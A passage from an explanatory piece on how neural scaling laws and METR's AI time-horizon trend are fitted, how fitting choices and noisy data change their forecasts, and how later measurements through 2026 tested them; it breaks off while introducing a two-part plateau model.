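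Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested this on two-layer models. When they counted the embedding table in the model's size, the best size and the best amount of data grew with compute at almost the same rate, as Hoffmann had found. When they left it out, the best size grew as compute to the power 0.74, almost exactly Kaplan's result. Tomer Porian and colleagues also found that the learning-rate schedule (how the size of the training steps changes during training) and other training settings mattered, and they reproduced both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results by changing them. Barkeshli and colleagues did not need to change the schedule, but suggest that it may matter more in deeper models.

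The estimated exponent also depends on the range of the data. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, started from an exponent of 0.67, estimated on smaller runs in the Chinchilla data, and got 0.53 after correcting for the curve's bend.

Both teams had many more data points than free parameters, so the formulas for error in a fitted line would have given narrow ranges for both. Those ranges would not account for a difference in what the teams counted as a weight. Kaplan's team did find that their law had a limit, because far beyond the sizes they tested, their equation for computing power contradicted their equation for data. The point where this happened moved a lot with small changes in the exponents.

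Leaving out the floor E also affects extrapolation. Under Kaplan's law, doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 5%, and 10,000 times as many weights would halve it. Under the Chinchilla law, a loss of 1.97 cannot fall below 1.82. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve to six models from the Pythia series. Without a floor, the exponent was nearly half as large as with one, and the squared error was almost ten times as large.

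### A replication from a published chart

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have DeepMind's measurements, so they reconstructed 245 of them from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five outliers, models trained on very little data for their size, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the other 240.

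The published parameters matched the rebuilt data badly, for two reasons:

- The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a data set of 100 billion tokens, this raises the data term by 13%.
- Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best values. The team later confirmed this.

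The published parameters implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, and its two other methods of analysis also supported roughly 20. The refit gave about 20 as well, so the formula was adequate and the error was in the fitting.

Hoffmann's team also put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a range 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a range about 50 times as wide from their 240 runs. Because such ranges narrow with the square root of the number of runs, a range as narrow as the published one would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000 in total. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. They estimated their range by refitting resampled data, but the fitting program stopped too early each time, so the values hardly moved from where they started.

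Even a correct fit doesn't determine the individual parameters well. Besiroglu and colleagues put B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, while the published value was 411. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that this happens because changing A or B barely affects the fit near the best values, even with noise-free data. They avoid the problem by searching numerically only over α and β, since ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B directly for any given pair.

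### Choices that papers leave out

Other teams could find Hoffmann's mistake because the chart was detailed enough for them to reconstruct the data. Many papers provide less detail. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, of which 45 gave a numerical law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided scores or trained models. Among the papers that stated how many data points they used, most had fewer than 50, and one had four. Most papers did not meaningfully test their law. The survey found no agreement on how far a scaling law can be extended.

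Margaret Li and her co-authors then refitted three data sets, the rebuilt Chinchilla data, Porian's and their own, while changing one decision at a time. Every decision changed the result. Two of the tests resemble the post hoc choices in fits to the planets:

- They fitted only runs with at most 18 tokens per weight, and then only runs with at least 22. For large computing budgets, the first fit put the best ratio below 18 and the second put it above 22. Experimenters who train models only near the ratio they expect can therefore end up confirming it.
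- They started the fitting program from Hoffmann's published values and got nearly the same values back. A search from 4,500 starting points found a fit with a smaller error.

As with the planets, none of these decisions shows in the finished formula.

Another common method uses more parameters than it appears to. For each of several computing budgets, researchers train models of different sizes, fit a parabola to the losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. Then they fit a line through the lowest points. Each parabola has three parameters and the line has two, so five budgets require 17 parameters, compared with five for the Chinchilla formula. The true curve is also not a parabola, and when Czech and colleagues applied the method to noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla formula, it gave the wrong scaling law.

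Czech and colleagues also refitted the data Meta had published for its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the formula. They estimate that following that recommendation would waste 6.5% of the computing power, worth about $1.4 million, with a 90% range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Most of the error came from budgets where the tested sizes were not centred on the best one, or where the curve was too flat to locate its lowest point. After they removed those budgets, the two methods nearly agreed.

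Loss changes very little near the best ratio of tokens to weights, so even a large error in the recommended amount of data raises it only slightly. In the worked example, doubling Chinchilla's weights and halving its tokens would cut the ratio from 20 to 5 but raise the predicted loss by only 0.2%. Scaling laws can therefore predict loss accurately and still imply different ways to divide computing power between weights and tokens.

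### Errors at the edges of the data

The Chinchilla formula predicts loss by adding a term for model size to a term for data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (*Predictable Scale*, 2025) tested this by training about 1,000 models, using about 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They found that extra data affected the loss of larger and smaller models differently. The Chinchilla formula fitted an average of these effects, so it worked best for mid-sized models. Its predicted loss was too low for small data sets and too high for large ones.

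Their replacement, Farseer, has nine free parameters and lets the effect of data depend on model size. They found its form by trying combinations of simple functions, such as logarithms and powers, and keeping the best. Because they chose the form after seeing the data, a close fit to that data would be weak evidence for it, so they tested Farseer on six combinations of size and data outside the fitted grid. One was a model with 25.1 billion weights, about four times as many as the largest in the grid. The average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

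Researchers at Meta got similar accuracy within the data from a much smaller change. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add one exponent, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. Any other value makes the benefit of data depend on the model's size. They fitted all three laws to the Farseer runs and to their own grid of runs. The table gives the average percentage error for held-out runs within the range of the fitted runs, and for runs with both more weights and more training data than any in the fit.

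| Law | Free parameters | Farseer runs, inside | Farseer runs, far outside | Meta runs, inside | Meta runs, far outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.77 | 2.46 | 0.81 | 5.17 |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.41 | 2.31 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Farseer | 9 | 1.73 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 3.98 |

Adding a sixth parameter helped, but adding three more did not. The far-outside columns contain only seven runs from the Farseer data and three from Meta's, and the three laws are about equally accurate on those seven. The Farseer law also did much worse here than in its own paper. Videau and colleagues fitted it to fewer runs, and they say such a flexible formula may be hard to fit. They tried several fitting programs, including Farseer's own.

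The Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995 inside the Farseer data and 0.992 inside Meta's, so a nearly perfect fit inside the data did not rule out larger errors outside it. Expressing errors as percentages of the loss also makes them look small, because most of the loss is a floor that scaling cannot remove. At Chinchilla's scale, an error of 2.5% is larger than the improvement from using four times as much computing power.

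Skaling has some independent support. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found the same interaction between size and data in separate runs, and Skaling predicted a held-out model with 1.7 billion weights better than the Chinchilla formula did. On the original Chinchilla data, however, the two are about equally accurate.

The loss floor, E, is the least certain part of the fitted curve. On the Farseer data, the Chinchilla fit puts E at 0.45 and the Skaling fit puts it at 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is near zero. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data are consistent with either a high floor or a slowly falling curve. Forecasts for much larger models depend on which is correct.

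The advice about data is also uncertain. Farseer's formula implies that the best number of tokens per weight rises with computing power. Videau and colleagues estimated this number directly from the same runs and found that it falls, but on their own grid, their formula implies that it rises.

Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a small neural network, which is more flexible than the Chinchilla formula, predicted held-out Chinchilla runs with about half the formula's squared error, and they recommended using such methods instead. But they chose the held-out runs at random, so most fell within the range of the runs used for fitting. The test therefore does not show how well the network would predict results for larger models, where no formula constrains its predictions.

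*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a function that joins several power laws smoothly, with a break wherever the slope changes. Each break adds three parameters, for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. With enough breaks, the function can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence for it. The paper reports that the function also extrapolates accurately, and that a few breaks are usually enough. But a fit can include only breaks that have already begun to affect the data, so it would miss a change of slope that begins beyond the largest model measured.

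### Predicting the loss of GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known successful forecast from a scaling law, and described it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before training GPT-4, its researchers had trained a series of much smaller models with the same method. They fitted a curve with three free parameters to the results:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using any results from that run. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, and it was very close to the prediction.

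Several things made this forecast easier than most. The curve has only one variable, computing power, so it doesn't have to predict the effect of every combination of model size and data. OpenAI had also worked to make its training behave the same way at every scale, because adjusting settings by trial and error on the largest run wasn't feasible. And loss is an average over a very large number of predicted tokens, so each measurement has little noise.

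The data also covered a long range of computing power. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the runs in OpenAI's chart, including GPT-4, span about ten orders of magnitude. The small runs therefore covered about six, and the forecast extended that range by another four.

Videau and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind of curve. They divided the Farseer runs into 14 groups, each with a fixed ratio of tokens to weights. In each group, they held out the eight runs that used the most compute and fitted a three-parameter curve to the rest. The average error on the 112 held-out runs was 0.99%, compared with 2.34% for a single Chinchilla formula fitted to all the groups. Near the best ratio, the three-parameter curves had an error of 0.77%, lower than that of every other law.

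GPT-4 is only one successful prediction, and OpenAI could have left a failed one out of its report. The evidence is still far better than for the Titius–Bode law, because OpenAI set the formula before the result existed and extended it by a factor of 10,000. It supports extending a scaling law when the training method stays the same, but is much weaker evidence about what happens when the method changes.

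### Why loss might follow a power law

The curve would be safer to extrapolate if a theory explained it, as Newton's theory of gravity explained Kepler's law. Researchers have proposed several explanations for scaling laws, most of them based on the statistics of the training text.

The most specific comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They argue that more data helps mainly because the model learns to use words further back in the text. The argument has three steps:

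- The statistical link between two tokens gets weaker with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−κ). In a data set of D tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√D. The furthest distance at which a model can learn anything therefore grows as D^(1/(2κ)).
- Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ).
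- Putting the furthest distance into the second formula gives a loss above the floor that falls as D^(−γ/(2κ)).

They measured γ and κ separately, so the formula has no free parameter to fit to the loss curve. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, γ was 0.325 and κ was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Models trained on each collection matched these exponents over most of the range tested.

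This is a much stronger result than a close fit, but the measurement of γ is not fully independent, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of language models trained on the same text. The range is also short. Their largest data sets let models use a few tens of tokens of preceding text, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. In the Wikipedia data, the link between tokens weakens at a different rate beyond a distance of about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the exponent should change, and the curve should bend, once a model has enough data to use longer distances.

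A few words are very common and a great many are rare, and their frequencies follow a power law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) shows that this distribution is enough to produce a scaling law for model size in a simple model that predicts each token from the one before. The paper's curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text.

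Barkeshli and colleagues obtained scaling laws from data that contained no power law. They trained small models to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 53,000 random links. A power law with a floor fitted the losses better than an exponential, with squared errors about seven times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for the amount of data. They also trained models on simplified versions of English. The exponent for model size was about 1 when the text kept only the statistics of neighbouring word pairs, and about half that when a small language model had generated the text. The exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5.

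Power-law data are therefore sufficient for a scaling law in some settings but not necessary. Because different causes produce the same type of curve, a good fit can't show which one applies to a large language model. In all of these theories the exponents depend on the data, so an exponent measured on web pages may not apply to a model trained on a different mixture. Zhao and Ren add that the curve for a mixture can bend even if each part follows its own power law. The model soon learns most of what it can from the easy parts, and the parts it learns most slowly then determine how fast it improves. On this account, a single power law is an approximation that changes gradually with scale, which is consistent with the errors that Farseer and Skaling were built to correct.

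### Why a law for loss does not forecast abilities

People who ask where AI is going usually want to know what it will be able to do, but scaling laws predict loss, which is an average over every token in a test. Most of those tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill, so a skill can improve a lot while the loss barely changes. Suppose a task needs 100 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 37% of the time. If such steps make up 1% of the test text, and the model's probability for the right token in them rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the total loss falls by about 0.0004. That is 0.02% of Chinchilla's loss, much less than the error of any scaling law.

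Margaret Li and her co-authors describe a dispute among researchers over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models had abilities that smaller ones lacked. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly. Both descriptions are true in the worked example, where the rate of correct steps rises gently and the rate of finished tasks jumps. Someone who needs the finished task still can't tell from the loss when the jump will come.

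A second curve could relate loss to success on a task, and some researchers have found such relationships. But that curve has its own free parameters, and fitting it requires data from models that can already do at least part of the task. Companies also train their models further after pretraining, which can change what a model can do without changing the base model's pretraining loss.

A scaling law also contains no dates. Forecasting the loss of a model in 2030 requires a forecast of how much computing power its developer will use, just as a forecast from Wright's law requires a forecast of production. Training methods may also change. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights during training, and gives each its own factors in the formula. Newer optimizers reach the same loss with 1.3 to 1.4 times less computing power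 than the usual one, according to the survey in the paper on logarithmic-time schedules. The records of loss that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 combine such improvements with growth in computing power, so they are not scaling laws in this sense.

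## The trend in AI time horizons and the data behind it

Unlike a scaling law, the time-horizon chart that METR published in March 2025 plots a measure of ability against dates, so forecasters can extend it directly to predict when AI will do work that takes people weeks or months. But its points are less certain than planetary distances, because METR has to fit a curve to get each one before fitting a line through them all.

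### How METR makes one point

METR starts with a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks the result. The version in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, up from 170, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR measures how long a task takes people by timing skilled professionals, typically about four per task, whom it pays to attempt it. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a one-hour attempt and a four-hour attempt average two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

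Each AI model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, a type of sigmoid, which here falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. Alexander Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives a formula that is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is an AI model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Each model has its own values of the two free parameters, h and β. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β).

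For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. On this curve, the model has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 81% for a one-hour task and 22% for a 100-hour task. The 22% is an extrapolation, because none of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always passes with tasks that it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with the 60% or so expected if attempts were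 independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the evidence behind a point is closer to 228 results than to the 1,400 or more attempts.

### The line through the record-setters

METR plots the logarithm of h against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which adds two free parameters. The slope gives the doubling time. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the first step does not force them to grow over time.

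The first chart covered models from 2019 to early 2025 and showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. The new task set of January 2026 made the faster pace look more likely. The table shows the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

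| Models in the fit | Old task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023 onward | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 | 89 |

The forecast depends heavily on the year the fit starts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the new tasks. One more year of growth gives 19 hours at the rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023 and 92 hours at the rate since 2024. The fit from 2019 includes only three record-setting models that the fit from 2023 leaves out, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR had not run those three on the new tasks, so it kept their old horizons in the new trend.

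The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Those changes alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new value is inside the old interval, but METR points out that the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, whereas the old and new sets overlap heavily.

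### What an R² of 0.98 is worth

METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its original line. The R² is high partly because METR includes a model in the fit only if its horizon was the longest so far. The points are therefore in increasing order before the line is fitted, like the planets' distances. There were 17 record-setters among the 33 models in METR's old data, 11 among the 14 in the new data, and 15 in the data that other analysts refitted in early 2026.

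Putting numbers in increasing order is enough to produce a high R². Fifteen random numbers sorted this way have an expected R² of 0.95 against evenly spaced dates, and about 0.91 if the dates are also random. An R² of 0.98 is better, since it leaves 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 5% to 9% for the sorted random numbers.

Fitting only record-setting models also leaves out models that fall below the line. METR's January table gives horizons on the old task set for ten leading models of 2025. Three of them set no record, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 122-minute horizon was shorter than the 138 minutes GPT-5 had already reached. A line fitted to all ten has an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the seven record-setters. The doubling time hardly changes, at 150 days for all ten and 147 for the seven. METR has also measured weaker models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and including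 them would probably widen the difference in R².

Even a fit to the record-setting models of 2025 has an R² well below 0.98, mainly because one year covers a short range of horizons. R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the points. If models typically miss the line by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4, R² is 0.98 over the 12 or 13 doublings between GPT-2 (a few seconds) and Opus 4.5 (about five hours). Over three doublings, the same scatter gives 0.75. The high R² is good evidence that horizons have grown by a factor of several thousand at a fairly steady pace, but weak evidence on whether the pace changed in the last year or two.

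### Why the newest points are the least certain

METR estimates the uncertainty of each horizon by resampling its data, a method called the bootstrap. It draws groups of similar tasks at random, with some drawn more than once and others left out. It resamples the tasks in each group and the attempts at each task in the same way, then refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

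METR first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Earlier models had intervals of about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the intervals imply, because all the models attempt the same tasks, and an unusually easy or hard set shifts their horizons together.

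The larger task set narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6, released later, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The intervals grew because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. To find the length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. shash42 (2025) had already complained in *How to game the METR plot* that the range in which the 2025 models were improving contained just 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a horizon. shash42 also argued that companies train their models on very similar problems.

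In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend's figure of just under 20. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra had to revise the forecast, calling it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That single point was weaker evidence than it looked, because a doubling every 196 days would have given about 7 hours for a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

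### Choices in the analysis

The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks METR had, but not for the choice of curve or errors in the human times. Barry tested how much these matter. The table shows how each change affects the 50% horizons of recent models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a fitting mistake | Up to 20% lower |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
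| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for other models |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | About 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

The mistake was a term in the fitting program that favoured small values of β, which made the curve too shallow. For the strongest models, a curve that is too shallow crosses 50% at too long a task length. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026.

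Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a task that takes a person a minute, but models do sometimes fail such tasks. The program can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. When Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed strictly better performance.

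Noise in the human task times also pushes the newest horizons up. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, and those tasks determine the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This extrapolation beyond the data is one reason for the wide range in the table.

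A few task results can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. Removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 solved one of the five on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine.

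Nearly all the changes lower the newest horizons. Most leave them within METR's intervals, but an interval of 5 to 66 hours excludes very little. Barry also predicted each AI's results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The best predictions came from a simpler model in which every AI has the same slope, β. For 20 AIs, this reduces the number of free parameters from 40 to 21, and the improvement suggests that METR's separate slopes were partly fitting noise.

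### Whether human time measures difficulty

Both versions of the curve treat difficulty as rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. If so, a tenfold longer horizon represents the same gain in ability anywhere on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that can rise quickly or slowly but never fall, and used the same curve for every AI.

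The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a typical half-hour task was hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's, mostly for GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon estimate was outside METR's 95% interval.

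They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on human time, and these scores, after rescaling, match METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart can therefore be a reasonable record of ability even where its horizons are wrong in human hours. But the match also means the exponential comes partly from the scale. Equal steps in difficulty correspond to equal ratios of human time, so ability scores that rise in a straight line become exponential growth when METR converts them into hours.

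Extending the line past 30 hours therefore means extrapolating both how ability changes with date and how task difficulty changes with human time. METR has no data on the second relationship for tasks that long. Nguyen and Fithian warn that that relationship could turn flat or steep again, in which case a one-month horizon would represent much less or much more progress than the line implies.

The time a task takes humans can also predict AI success poorly or not at all. OpenAI found that its models' success on freelance coding tasks did not correlate with the tasks' prices, which should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

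### Kwa's defence of the slope

Kwa accepts most of these limitations but argues that the slope holds despite them. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so an error in any one horizon hardly changes a line fitted over that range. Kwa writes that the result is the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

Time horizons doubled 12.5 times in the 81 months between the releases of GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, or once every 6.5 months on average. If METR overestimated Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of two, there were 11.5 doublings and the average was 7.0 months, while an underestimate by the same factor would mean 13.5 doublings and an average of 6.0 months.

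An error in a single measured horizon changes the estimated doubling time far more over a short period than over a long one. In the new data, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, which is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or 113 days each. If the last horizon were off by a factor of two, the doubling time would be 80 or 193 days. The long-run doubling time is therefore well established, but the evidence that growth has accelerated is much more sensitive to measurement errors because it comes from a short period.

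ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by recalculating the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Assuming a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

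These checks work because the errors affect short and long tasks in roughly the same way. An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the line, and Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham points out that METR did not time most of the longest tasks. If experts consistently overestimate how long those tasks take, part of the apparent acceleration in 2025 is not real. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Settling either question would require more timed attempts at long tasks.

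Kwa also warns that the horizon isn't the time an AI can work unattended, and that a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean an AI can do a day's work in most jobs. The tasks used to measure it are self-contained, whereas most projects that take months involve other people. Horizons also differ between types of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

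### The end of the old series and the November update

On 8 May 2026, METR added the last model in the public series, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. METR does not promise to measure every notable model, so its record-setters are the best of those it tested.

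*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) resumed the series on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

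If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown 7.5-fold since Opus 4.5, in about a year. That growth would have taken until the middle of 2027 at the rate since 2019 and until December 2026 at the rate since 2023, so the more recent trend was much closer. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks between the two measurements, and its previous change of tasks also made growth look faster.

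Models did poorly on the new open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations they designed useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on work that a program can check, and until November all of METR's tasks were of that type. METR's trend line is therefore a forecast for such work, and extending it to work that needs judgment requires a further assumption.

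Data from inside the AI companies point to the same gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's own research work with estimates of what METR's method would give. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may be due to the conversion, because the estimates come from an index of many benchmarks, not from METR's tasks. A large gap in level is also compatible with Kwa's defence, which concerns only the slope. That defence is harder to reconcile with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a very short record, but it covers real work, which is what most people want the chart to forecast.

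### The expenditure horizon

METR has also proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that doesn't need ever longer tasks. It applies to problems where progress is measured by a number that people can keep improving, such as the time needed to train a model. In METR's experience, AI agents, which are models that work through a problem on their own, do better than people on small budgets but stop finding improvements sooner. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents and people do equally well. Above it, people achieve more for the same money.

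METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two frequent contributors told METR that cutting the training time by another 1% takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. An agent with an expenditure horizon of $3,000 therefore achieves a speedup of about 1.2% before people become more cost-effective.

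The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the final programs again. Training times vary from run to run, and METR's curves tracked each agent's best result so far, which can only get better, so a lucky run could look like an improvement. The record-setters on the time-horizon chart rise for the same reason, but METR can't remove the effect there by repeating the measurement.

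The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares these figures with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that has gone into the contest, and notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5. A pass-or-fail task records only whether an agent passed a threshold, while a speedup records how far it got, so METR needs fewer attempts to tell two models apart using speedups. But the measure also has a ceiling, because once agents outperform people at every budget, the two curves no longer cross and there is no expenditure horizon. So far METR has results for one problem and five models, with a human cost based on two interviews and an AI's estimates, which is too little data to fit a trend.

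## Rival curves fitted to the same AI data, and how later data judged them

Many curves besides METR's line pass close to its data points. Some analysts have used the same horizons to forecast a plateau within months, and others to forecast an infinite horizon on a particular date. METR has since measured several newer models, so some of these forecasts can now be checked.

### A sigmoid past its midpoint

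In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the data fit a slowdown as well as they fit continued exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took 15 record-setting models from METR's old data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons, which is equivalent to

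h = γ / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the horizon in minutes and t is the release date. The curve has three free parameters: the ceiling γ, the steepness k, and the inflection point t₀, which is the date when growth starts to slow down. The best fit put t₀ at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also tried a sigmoid in its original study, but that curve's inflection point came out far in the future.

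Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are. Their version for the machine-learning conference ICML states the same aim in its abstract but has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

They also offered a reason for a plateau. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues think that the ability of ordinary models levelled off at about that time, and that reasoning kept the total growing. Their second model therefore has two parts:

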